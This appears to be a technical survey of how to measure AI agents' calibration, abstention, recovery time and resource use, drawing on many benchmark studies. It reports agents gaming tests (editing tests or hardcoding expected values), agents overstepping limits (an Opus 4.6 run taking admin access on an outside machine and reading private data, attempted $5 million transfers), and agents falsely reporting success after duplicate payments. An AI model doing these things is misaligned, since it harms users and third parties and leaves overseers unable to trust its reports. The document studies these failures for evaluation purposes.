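Expected calibration error (ECE) groups episodes with similar confidence. Princeton's *Methodology* uses ten bins of equal width. In each bin b, it takes the gap between the success rate and the mean confidence, and it weights this gap by the bin's share of the N episodes:

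ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |success rate in b − mean confidence in b|.

Episodes 1 and 2 share the top bin, where the mean confidence is 0.95 and the success rate is 0.5, a gap of 0.45. The other three episodes each have a bin to themselves, with gaps of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.55. This gives

ECE = 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.37.

Five episodes are far too few for a reliable estimate. A bin with one episode shows a gap whenever the agent reports a confidence other than 0 or 1, even if the agent is well calibrated.

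Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The three successes (episodes 1, 3 and 4) and two failures (episodes 2 and 5) make six pairs. Episode 5 has lower confidence than all three successes, which gives 3 points. Episode 2 ties with episode 1 and has higher confidence than episodes 3 and 4, which gives half a point. AUROC is therefore 3.5 / 6 = 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

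The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, here 1.2925 / 5 = 0.26. Lower is better, but Princeton subtracts both the ECE and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

The three measures can disagree. An agent that reported 0.6 confidence in all five episodes would have a perfect ECE of 0, because three of the five succeeded. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because it rates successes and failures the same. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly better than the original agent's, even though its confidence reports would not help anyone decide which results to check.

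The original agent's answers are a little more useful. If the company accepts only results with a confidence of at least 0.75, it keeps four episodes, and three are right. If it accepts everything, three out of five are right. But at a threshold of 0.9, it keeps only two episodes, and one is wrong. Princeton also calculates a risk-coverage score, which summarises how the error rate changes as the company accepts a larger share of the results.

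### Calibration and discrimination in the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably from older models to newer ones. Many older models reported high confidence on tasks they had failed. The Claude models were generally the best calibrated on both benchmarks, GAIA (research questions) and τ-bench (customer service). Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model on GAIA. Every model was overconfident on τ-bench, though the newer Claude models were somewhat less so.

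Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Still, most models could raise their accuracy modestly on GAIA by withholding their least confident answers. On τ-bench, this worked no better for most models than withholding answers at random, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 had modest success.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outcomes on τ-bench are becoming easier for models to predict because there are few possible actions and the simulated customer's replies give hints. GAIA's tasks depend on the open web, where problems are harder to predict.

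A company that uses a well-calibrated agent with poor discrimination might know that about 30 percent of its results are wrong, but not which ones. It would have to check all of them or accept the errors.

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key also distort these measures. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved more than any other dimension, mainly because calibration improved.

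### Confidence before an irreversible action

Confidence matters most just before an irreversible action, when the agent can still stop. Let B be the benefit of a correct action, L the loss from a wrong one and p the probability that the action is correct. Acting is worthwhile on average only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

p > L / (B + L).

If a correct deletion saves $10 of an employee's time and a wrong one costs $1,000, the confidence threshold for deleting without checking is 1,000 / 1,010, or about 99 percent, so an agent that is 95 percent confident should check first.

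Such high thresholds are difficult to test. If an agent's claims of 99 percent confidence are accurate, only one in 100 will be wrong, so an evaluator needs hundreds of such claims to tell whether the true figure is 99 or 97 percent. The difference barely affects the Brier score, because the penalty for a success at 0.97 confidence is only 0.0009.

Questions about an agent's confidence should be specific to the risk. The database agent might be 90 percent confident of completing its task and still have no idea whether the saved file contains all 14 records. The risk of the deletion depends on whether that file is complete, so the evaluator should ask the agent how likely that is, and can grade the answer by opening the file.

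### Knowing when not to act

One way to test whether an agent recognises its limits is to see whether it stops when it should. *AgentAbstain* does this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ by one change, which gives the agent a good reason not to carry out the second. In one case, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document, but a registry lists a 2025 version. The agent should refuse or ask for clarification. It gets credit for a pair only if it does so and also completes the unchanged task, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

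The study tested 17 models, running each task once per model. The table shows three of them and the average.

| Model | Acts when it should | Stops when it should | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models have almost the same paired score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro more often carried on when it should have stopped, while Opus 4.7 more often failed to act when it should have. For 15 of the 17 models, success at a task was associated with slightly less success at stopping in the paired task, so a benchmark that measures only task completion would not show which agents stop when they should.

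Missing information explains only some of the failures. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the run, 74 percent of failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output. Models were best at stopping when they lacked a suitable tool and worst when two sources of evidence conflicted.

Agents took no more care when a task involved changing something, stopping correctly in 58.5 percent of such tasks, compared with 61.8 percent of tasks that asked only for information. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three models tried to send $5 million from a simulated bank account and failed only because the balance was too low.

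In 17.8 percent of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took no critical action but didn't refuse or ask for clarification either. *AgentAbstain* counts these runs as failures. They do no direct harm, but a user may not realise that the task needs attention. A per-episode record should therefore show whether the agent refused or asked for clarification, as well as whether it took a critical action.

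The timing of a stop matters too. Luo, Wen and Wang's *Agentic Abstention* (2026) adapts shopping, computer terminal and question-answering benchmarks so that some tasks become impossible, for example because an item is missing from the shop. According to Bouke, the study labels each abstention as timely, delayed or failed. Bouke also cites HopRefusalBench, in which agents abandoned between 20 and 67 percent of their initially correct refusals after searching further, depending on the model. An evaluator who checked only at the start would have missed these reversals.

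### Tasks with a missing tool

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) present FeasiGen, a method for turning solvable tasks into impossible ones. They had three strong models solve existing benchmark tasks, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed those tools, which produced 1,036 tasks. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 283 and found that 94.7 percent were truly impossible.

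The main measure is the false continue rate, the share of impossible tasks on which the agent goes ahead. Averaged over four benchmarks, it ranged from 23.5 percent for GPT-5.5 to 73.9 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. Continuing until failure used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

The prompt told every model to judge feasibility before starting, so these rates may understate how often agents continue without that instruction. A further experiment suggests that how an agent plans makes a large difference. Cheng and colleagues split the work between a planner model that listed the steps and an executor model that carried them out.

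| Model | False continue rate alone | False continue rate as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

The ranges cover different executors. Cheng and colleagues think planning helps because the planner has to work out which tools the task requires before any tool is used. The models that were worst at stopping when they worked alone made the best planners. But a planner that rejected every task would have a false continue rate of zero, so evaluators need to log over-refusal here too.

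Cheng and colleagues also report that models correctly completed many of the impossible tasks (223 for GPT-5.5), and suspect that the models had memorised the answers. But for all nine models, the number of completed tasks equals the number of false continues, which would mean that every run that continued succeeded. That contradicts the figures for the cost of failure. The table probably counts all runs that continued, whether or not they succeeded, so it is weak evidence of memorisation.

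### An option to flag the task

Some agents cheat instead of stopping. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this with coding tasks whose automatic tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 4, while a changed test requires 5. The agent is supposed to follow the instructions, so it can pass only by cheating. Some agents edited the test, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the value it required.

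The harder tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects. One version adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the tasks in this version, even though the instructions in its prompt were to stop and explain any faulty test. It had no way to do so, because the harness kept returning the results of failed tests and prompting another attempt.

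Zhong and colleagues then let the agent end the run by sending a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent, and the rate for OpenAI's older o3 model fell from 49 to 12 percent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated on 50 percent of tasks without it. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

The prompt's wording alone could have a similar effect. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time when the prompt told it to pass all tests, and 1 percent of the time when told to stop if a test was wrong. The choice of prompt did not significantly change its results on normal problems.

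The fall in cheating from 54 to 9 percent doesn't show how many runs ended with a flag, because the other 91 of every 100 runs with the option could be any mixture of flags and honest failures. Bouke notes that the results are consistent with more stopping, but that offering the option may also have made the agent less inclined to cheat. Recording each flag as a separate ending would help tell these explanations apart. In Bouke's audit, only 26 of 102 evaluations treated a safe stop as a full outcome of its own.

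Some of the altered tests were also faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, excluded 66 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests and 54 of the 348 with a single changed value, because the changed test files didn't work, and some didn't compile. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the correct solution failed each altered test, but any solution fails a test file that doesn't compile, so this check misses such files. Even an agent willing to cheat may fail these tasks, so the published rates are less precise than they look.

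### Stop attempts and honoured stops

An agent can also try to stop but be unable to. In the fourth incident in Anthropic's investigation, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. It accidentally gave the target the same network address as another machine, which cut off the target and made the task impossible. The model recognised this and tried to stop eight times, but its abort command did not work and the run continued each time.

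Meanwhile, it looked for other routes and found a machine belonging to an outside organisation. It used a password from a file there to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended when its token budget ran out.

If the log recorded only how this run ended, it would show an exhausted budget. A single yes-or-no field for safe stops would contain "no". Separate fields would show 8 stop attempts, 0 honoured stops and at least one out-of-scope effect.

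Bouke's model also makes this distinction. It separates the safe-stop hazard, g_t, from q_t, the probability that the agent tries to stop at attempt t. The two are equal only if the harness carries out every attempt to stop. In this run, q_t was clearly above zero, but a safe stop was impossible. The harness therefore needs fixing, whereas an agent that never tries to stop needs different training or instructions.

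The record should also show whether the agent stopped before or after the first harmful effect. In another of the four incidents, an internal Anthropic research model broke into an outside system, then ended its attack when it realised that the target was real. That was too late to count as a safe stop, and it may also have been due to chance. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had backed off, it backed off again in only about 5 percent of the reruns.

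## How is recovery time measured?

Recovery time is the interval between two events, and evaluators choose different events. A per-episode record can hold five timestamps:

- Fault: a tool fails or the agent makes a mistake.
- Detection: the agent, the harness or a person notices.
- Start of repair: the agent takes the first action meant to fix the problem.
- Restored state: the damage is gone.
- Resumed progress: the agent takes its next useful step on the task.

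Suppose the database agent deletes the wrong customer's record. It notices four steps later and asks an employee for permission to restore the saved copy. The employee agrees after 20 minutes.

| Event | Step | Clock time | Tokens used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 8 | 10:00:00 | 30,000 |
| Detection | 12 | 10:01:20 | 38,000 |
| Start of repair | 14 | 10:21:40 | 42,000 |
| Restored state | 15 | 10:22:00 | 44,000 |
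| Resumed progress | 17 | 10:22:40 | 48,000 |

An evaluator could report a recovery time of 20 seconds (1 step), from the start of repair to the restored state, or 22 minutes and 40 seconds (9 steps), from the fault to resumed progress. The time from fault to restored state is how long the customer's record was missing. The time from detection to restored state leaves out the four steps in which the agent hadn't noticed its mistake, so an agent that notices late but repairs quickly would still score well on it.

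*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recorded three of these times for errors that agents made on ordinary computer tasks. In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem at step 5 and got back to the airline's page at step 8. Recovery took five steps, because the agent needed two to notice the error and three more to repair it.

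Some detection timestamps may be missing. Of the 725 errors that agents repaired in this dataset, 172 had no separate moment of recognition. For example, an agent might switch between two product pages and then simply choose the right one. The detection field should stay empty in such cases, because a guess would distort the average time to detection.

### Steps, seconds, tokens and human minutes

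Recovery time can be measured in steps, which are easy to count and don't depend on server speed, but one agent may do in a single step what another does in five. Measuring in seconds matters most when the environment keeps changing during the repair. *From Detection to Action* (2026), which uses language models to correct faults in chemical process equipment, reports both the time for each decision and the total time until the process is stable. It measures the total time from "fault onset (or detection)", and results with different starting points aren't comparable.

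Measuring recovery in seconds can also hide how much work the model did. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a standard agent needs three to five model calls, taking 1 to 2.5 seconds, to replace a failed email tool with a text message. The paper's own routing software switches tools in under a millisecond. A company might not notice the delay, but at 500 tool failures a day, the standard agent would make about 2,000 extra model calls.

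Human time needs two entries, one for how long the agent waits and one for how long the person works. In the example above, the agent waited 20 minutes for the employee, who may have spent only two minutes on the request. The waiting time matters for meeting a deadline, and the working time matters for the cost of staff.

### Mean time to recovery

Engineers have long summarised repairs by the mean time to recovery or repair (MTTR), which is the total repair time divided by the number of repairs. Together with the mean working time between failures (MTBF), it gives a machine's availability, the share of time that it works:

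availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

A machine that works for 10 hours between failures and takes 2 hours to repair is available 83 percent of the time.

*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts this measure to groups of agents whose reasoning has drifted off course. It divides recovery time into the time taken to detect the drift, decide on a response and carry it out. But its formula starts the clock when the system detects the drift, which excludes detection time. An evaluator can resolve this by starting the clock when the drift begins or by dropping detection time from the components.

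The paper's average for a whole system also gives every agent equal weight, however many faults it had. Suppose one agent has a single fault that takes 100 seconds to repair, and another has 99 faults that take one second each. The average of the two agents' means is 50.5 seconds, but the average over all 100 faults is about 2 seconds. In addition, Or suggests reporting the median, because a few repairs that wait for human approval can greatly increase the mean.

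Researchers disagree about whether MTTR belongs in an agent evaluation. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their reliability metrics because they consider it a property of the infrastructure that runs the model. Pan and colleagues include both the time to detect a failure and the time to repair it under recoverability. Leaving MTTR out makes sense for a server outage, but when an agent deletes the wrong record, how long the record stays missing depends largely on the agent's own behaviour.

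"Repair" can also mean work done by the developer. Pan and colleagues count retraining a model or tightening its permissions as a repair, which may take weeks. A per-episode record should include only repairs made during the run.

### Faults that the agent never repairs

Suppose an evaluator observes five faults for 20 steps each. The agent repairs three of them, after 2, 3 and 4 steps, and the other two are still unrepaired at the limit. The evaluator could summarise this in three ways:

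- The mean of the repaired cases is (2 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 3 steps.
- Counting the other two as 20 steps each, the mean is (2 + 3 + 4 + 20 + 20) / 5 = 9.8 steps.
- The median of all five is 4 steps.

The first figure ignores the two unrepaired faults. An agent that repaired only the easiest of the five, in 2 steps, would have an even lower mean. The second figure depends on the step limit. If the limit were 100 and the agent made the same three repairs, it would be 41.8. The median is 4 however long the other two repairs would have taken, because both faults were still unrepaired after 4 steps. But this also means the median doesn't distinguish an agent that would have repaired them at step 21 from one that never would have.

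A survival curve keeps more of the information by showing the share of faults still unrepaired after each step. Here it starts at 100 percent, falls to 80 percent at step 2, 60 percent at step 3 and 40 percent at step 4, and then stays flat until step 20. The median is the step where the curve first falls to 50 percent or below. The area under the curve up to step 20 is 9.8, which matches the second mean, so that mean is the average number of steps, out of the first 20, that a fault remained unrepaired.

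The observation time often differs between faults, because a fault near the end of the budget leaves the agent few steps to repair it. The standard method for such data, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, compares the repairs at each step only with the faults still under observation:

S(t) = product over repair times up to t of (1 − faults repaired / faults still unrepaired and under observation).

Suppose one of the two unrepaired faults happened one step before the budget ran out. Only four faults would still be under observation at step 2, so the curve would fall to 3/4 at step 2, 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 at step 3, and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 at step 4. The estimated median would then be 3 steps. If the agent sometimes stopped safely because it couldn't fix a fault, the evaluator should use the cumulative incidence of repair instead.

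Unrepaired errors can substantially change the median recovery time, as the dataset from Duan and colleagues shows. On desktop tasks, agents repaired 55 percent of 1,202 errors, taking a median of 2 steps and a maximum of 78. On web tasks, they repaired 33 percent of 201 errors, taking a median of 3 steps and a maximum of 48. Both medians cover only repaired errors. If unrepaired errors are ranked after all the repaired ones, the desktop median moves to about the 91st percentile of the repair times. The web median is then undefined, because agents repaired fewer than half of the errors.

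The web figures may understate recovery, because the logs contained no screenshots, so annotators may have missed some repairs. The web agent also used a different model and scaffold, so the gap between 55 and 33 percent doesn't show that web errors are harder to repair. Even among the three models on desktop tasks, the share of errors repaired ranged from 46 to 66 percent.

A survival curve can also help a company decide when to step in. In the five-fault example, waiting beyond step 4 achieved nothing. Duan and colleagues try to make this decision as soon as an error occurs. Their method uses the task and up to five recent steps to predict whether the agent will repair the error. Its F1 score, averaged over the two outcomes (repaired and not repaired), was 9 percent higher in relative terms than the best alternative's. A company would still have to weigh the disruption from an unnecessary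 interruption against the harm an unrepaired error could do in the meantime.

### Injected faults and natural errors

An evaluator who injects a fault knows when it happened and can give every agent the same one. With natural errors, someone has to judge from the log when the trouble began. Duan and colleagues had two language models label each run and three researchers check every label, but the researchers could see the models' answers, which may have influenced their judgment. Injected faults cover only what the evaluator thought of, so they are less representative of an agent's own mistakes than natural errors are.

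Results from injected faults depend on the software configuration, the workload and the timing of the fault, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a claim about recovery should state all three. It cites measurements by Vogel and colleagues in which the effect of a fault changed over successive failures, so a test with one fault per run could give misleading results.

The harness can even make recovery impossible. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) injected hardware faults that corrupted the model's output. Agents recovered from 3.3 to 25.9 percent of malformed tool calls, either by noticing that the intended change hadn't happened or by comparing the call with the tool's specification. They never recovered from "token storms", outputs that contained no valid action, because the benchmark, AgentDojo, ended the run whenever one occurred.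 A log should mark such faults as cut off by the harness.

Rabanser and colleagues measure recovery from injected faults without measuring time. Their fault robustness score compares accuracy with and without faults:

R_fault = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1).

An agent that completes 80 percent of tasks normally and 76 percent with faults scores 0.95. The score is the same whether the agent takes one step or forty to get past a fault, as long as it completes the task.

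Most models scored close to the maximum of 1, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully. The test may have been too easy to support this conclusion. If only about 2 percent of tool calls returned a fault to the agent, as the published pseudocode implies, an agent that made ten calls per task would encounter a fault in about 19 percent of its episodes. Even if it failed all of those episodes, it would score about 0.81. Evaluators would learn more from a score computed only from episodes in which a fault reached the agent.

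### Counting corrections

A simpler approach is to count repairs instead of timing them. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from one task to the next, defines one count for the times the agent finds and corrects its own error and another for the times the user corrects the agent, rolls back a command or otherwise intervenes. Its published results include success rates and token use but not these counts.

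The number of self-corrections is hard to interpret without the number of errors. An agent that makes ten errors and corrects eight has a higher count than one that makes one error and corrects it, but most users would prefer the second. User interventions are also hard to interpret, because users may step in after changing their minds, and a user who isn't watching won't step in at all. The log should link each correction to the error it fixed, and each intervention to a reason if the user gives one.

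### Recovering the task and recovering the environment

An agent can recover from a fault and still fail its task. In *Robotouille* (2025), a planning benchmark set in a simulated kitchen, agents recovered from 10 of 17 mistakes in one sample. Some of these agents still failed because recovery used too many of their remaining steps. If a per-episode record has only one field for recovery, marking such a run as either a success or a failure would be partly wrong.

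An agent can also complete its task after a fault but leave the environment worse than before, for example by sending a customer a duplicate invoice. In the hardware study, an agent counts as recovered only if it completes the user's task, while Duan and colleagues count each repaired error. The hardware study's recovery rates of 3.3 to 25.9 percent therefore can't be compared with the 55 percent of errors repaired on desktop tasks.

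### When a retry does damage

An agent that resends a payment after a timeout may charge the customer twice, as in UndoBench, but one that gives up may leave the bill unpaid. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 episodes with six simulated services. A ledger recorded every change the services made. A duplicate counted even if the agent later reversed it, because the customer had still paid twice until the refund arrived.

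The six strongest models produced duplicates at very different rates, depending on what had happened to the original request.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out, but reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| The service carried it out after a delay | Timeout | 56% |
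| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

In the first case, the models usually checked whether the change had gone through before they tried again. The same check failed when the request was still on its way, because the change hadn't happened yet. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request produced a duplicate. Most had waited for the service's documented display lag, but they counted it from the timeout instead of from when the request took effect. If a request takes effect after 90 seconds and the service shows changes 120 seconds late, the change becomes visible only 210 seconds after the agent sent the request.

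Li proves that checking can't solve this problem if the delay has no limit. The service might never carry out the request, or it might do so very late, and the agent can't tell which until the late request takes effect. To complete the task in the first case, the agent has to resend the request at some point. It will then do the same in the second case, and the customer pays twice.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request per key, so the agent can safely resend a request with the same key. When every service that needed keys accepted them, duplicates after a delayed request fell from 61 to 9 percent across four models. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when retrying.

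These results show that a short recovery time is a poor target on its own. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, agents that followed their usual approach took an average of 2.8 simulated minutes per episode and did everything exactly once in 34 percent of episodes. When software made them wait up to an hour before resending, they did everything exactly once in 84 percent of episodes, but took 50 minutes on average. An evaluator who compared these two approaches only by speed would prefer the first, which more often charged customers twice. With keys that software attached automatically, agents did everything exactly once in 94 percent of episodes and took an average of 1.5 minutes.

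Asking a person also helped. When a service offered no way to check, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87 percent of episodes with such faults, and their duplicate rate was 13 percent. When they could check, their duplicate rate was about 30 percent because they trusted out-of-date results. The simulated operator took 15 minutes to answer, so a measure of recovery speed would penalise models for asking, even though it was the safer choice.

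Automatic retries by the software around the agent reduced the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once from 72 to 50 percent. The Princeton fault test also retries automatically, but it can't detect this problem because a simulated timeout in its pseudocode always means that the tool did not run. In Li's experiment, requests that had never run were among the easiest cases, with duplicates in only 0.6 percent of episodes. According to Li, other fault benchmarks such as ToolMaze and ReliabilityBench measure task completion without tracking whether a failed request took effect, so duplicates don't lower the agent's score.

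The agents reported success in 90 percent of the episodes in which they had duplicated something. A recovery field based on the agent's final message would therefore mark most of these episodes as clean recoveries.

### Rolling back or starting again

An agent that has gone wrong can undo everything and start again, or undo only what conflicts with the goal. Zhai and colleagues compared these approaches in StreamBench, which simulates event planning, travel booking and report writing. The agent had to make repairs because the user changed the instructions partway through, not because of a fault, but the repair problem is similar. For example, if the user now wants an outdoor barbecue instead of an indoor dinner, the agent has to withdraw the old proposal but can keep most of its research.

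The table shows averages for runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. Wasted actions are those the agent took before the change and then discarded. Repair actions reverse or compensate for earlier ones. An LLM judge rated quality from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Quality | Wasted actions | Repair actions | Total steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo from the first conflict onwards | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 137,000 |
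| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 30.2 | 117,000 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

Undoing only the conflicting part gave about the same quality as a full restart, with far fewer wasted and repair actions. This matters most when repairs leave some loss, such as a cancellation fee. But a low count of these actions isn't good in itself, since the agents that undid nothing had no wasted actions yet left outdated bookings or messages in place.

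The ranking also depends on whether recovery is measured in steps or tokens. The targeted approach took fewer steps than a restart but used about 17 percent more tokens. The token totals overstate the agent's own use because they include the judge and the extra model calls that check each earlier action for a conflict. A company that pays for tokens might still prefer to restart if every action is easy to reverse, but not if the agent has already sent emails or booked flights.

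## Which resources should be counted?

The ranking of two agents can depend on which resource an evaluator counts, as it can with restarts and targeted repairs. A per-episode record can cover seven resources.

| Resource | What it measures | Who can observe it | What makes old figures misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Anyone who receives the provider's usage report | New models may divide the same text into more or fewer tokens |
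| Money | Charges for models and tools | Whoever pays the bill | Prices and billing rules change |
| Elapsed time | How long the user waits | Anyone running the harness | Servers get faster or busier |
| Tool calls | How often the agent acts on its environment | Anyone running the harness | A new tool may do the work of five old ones |
| Peak memory | The most working memory in use at once | Whoever runs the machine | Software updates change it |
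| Energy | Electricity used | Whoever runs the hardware | New chips do the same work with less |
| Human attention | Time people spend instructing, answering and checking | The people themselves; the log shows only when the agent asked for help | People get faster with practice |

Each episode's record should list the cost of running the agent separately from the money the agent spends. *BAGEN* calls these the internal and external budgets. A purchasing agent might use 50 cents' worth of tokens to place a $50,000 order, and if the two were added together, even a large change in the running cost would barely affect the total.

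An outside evaluator can't usually measure the energy used by a commercial model, because the model runs in the provider's data centre. Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues (2025), in *A2Perf*, measured it for small agents that they trained themselves to design chips, fill in web forms and control a walking robot. While an agent runs, their software records its power draw, memory use and time per decision. Average power multiplied by running time gives the energy of an episode, so a machine that draws 200 watts for three minutes uses 10 watt-hours. The team also asks researchers to report their processor models and software versions, because the same agent can use a very different amount of energy on another machine.

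### Tokens and prices

A token total is hard to interpret because providers charge different prices for different types of token. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four types on Anthropic's bills: new input, output, text written to a cache and text read from it. A cache stores the provider's processing of earlier text, so the provider charges much less when the model rereads that text.

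Most of the tokens an agent uses come from rereading its history. Suppose an episode has 30 steps, each step adds 2,000 tokens, and the harness sends the model the whole history at every step. The model receives 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 input tokens, of which only 60,000 are new. If new input costs $3 per million tokens and cached input costs $0.30, the bill is $0.18 + $0.26 = $0.44, ignoring output and any charge for writing to the cache. Someone who knew only the total number of tokens and applied the full price would estimate $2.79. Total input tokens grow with roughly the square of the number of steps, so an episode of 60 steps would use about four times as many.

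Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. They studied one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, more closely and found that cache reads were the largest part of its cost in every phase of the work, even though each cached token is cheap.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a more careful task specification can substantially reduce token use on some coding tasks, so the log should also include the exact instructions.

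To convert these quantities into money, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, add the token cost to the cost of the tools:

total cost = token cost + sum over tools of (number of calls × price per call).

The record should include the token and call counts, the model version and the date of the price list. If a provider halves its prices, an agent that does the same work will appear twice as efficient in dollars. Anyone with the counts can recalculate the older result at the new prices.

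### Two systems with the same number of completions

*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and the much smaller NanoBot. Both used GPT-4o mini, an older language model. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, OpenClaw completed 31 and NanoBot 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

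Salman and colleagues measured time and memory on 23 of these tasks.

| | OpenClaw | NanoBot |
|---|---|---|
| Fully completed | 6 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
| At least partly completed | 6 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| Median time | 34.1 seconds | 10.4 seconds |
| Median peak memory | 2,927 MiB | 136 MiB |

On average, OpenClaw took 2.98 times as long as NanoBot on the same task and used 19.4 times as much memory. These are geometric means, so a task that took ten times as long would cancel out one that took a tenth as long. The time ratio is fairly uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 1.8 to 5.1, but OpenClaw used more memory on every task. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, so the memory figures cover only the software around it. The memory difference would matter most to someone running the agent on a cheap computer or running many copies at once.

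The comparison doesn't show that OpenClaw's larger software caused the difference, because the two systems also had different tools and model settings. The completion counts are uncertain too. One person did all the scoring and knew which system had produced each result. When Salman and colleagues compared the scores for the 23 tasks with those for the same tasks in the larger set, 8 of OpenClaw's and 10 of NanoBot's differed, and the records don't show whether the differences came from new runs or from rescoring.

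Some of the resource data were also unusable. Ten records in the larger set each had zeros for startup time, processor use, memory and trace complexity, which Salman and colleagues treated as missing values. They dropped processor use entirely because some values exceeded 100 percent and nobody had recorded what they were percentages of. A log should therefore leave unmeasured fields empty and state the unit and measuring tool for the others.

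### Resource consistency

A company planning its spending needs to know how much the cost of a task varies between runs. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

Rabanser and colleagues turn this variation into a score. For each resource r, they divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation, CV_r. With R as the set of resources, such as cost, time and calls, the score is

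C_res = exp(−(1/|R|) × sum over r of CV_r).

It equals 1 if every run uses the same amount and approaches 0 as the variation grows.

Suppose four runs of a task cost 10 cents each and a fifth costs 60 cents. The mean and the standard deviation are both 20 cents, so the coefficient of variation is 1 and the score for cost alone is exp(−1) = 0.37. If all five runs take two minutes, the coefficient for time is 0. Averaging the two coefficients gives 0.5, for a combined score of exp(−0.5) = 0.61. Adding a resource that doesn't vary therefore makes the agent look more consistent, although its cost is just as unpredictable.

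Excluding failed runs can change the score even more. Rabanser and colleagues' appendix limits the measure to successful runs, but their main definition doesn't mention this limit. If the 60-cent run failed, leaving it out would raise the score for cost from 0.37 to 1. The restriction separates variation in cost from variation in success, but the company still pays for the failed run. The score also ignores the amount spent, so an agent that always costs $50 scores higher than one that costs between 10 and 20 cents.

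Rabanser and colleagues found that token and compute use varied widely, especially on GAIA. Consistency fell on GAIA's harder tasks for most models. Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on these tasks, which the paper describes as a "try harder" strategy.

Using more resources doesn't always make an agent more accurate. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the lowest-cost run to the next, then levelled off. In the higher-cost runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. An unusually high token count can therefore be a sign that an agent is stuck.

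### Liu and Li's cost vector

Money is a poor measure of cost when a cheap action can do great damage. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, give each event e in a trajectory three separate costs:

C(e) = (r, m, ρ),

where r is resource use, m is money and ρ is risk. Resource use can itself have several entries, such as tokens and milliseconds.

Suppose the database agent first compares 14 pairs of customer records, then deletes the older record in each pair without saving a copy.

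| | Comparing the records | Deleting without a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60,000 | 300 |
| Money | $0.20 | $0.001 |
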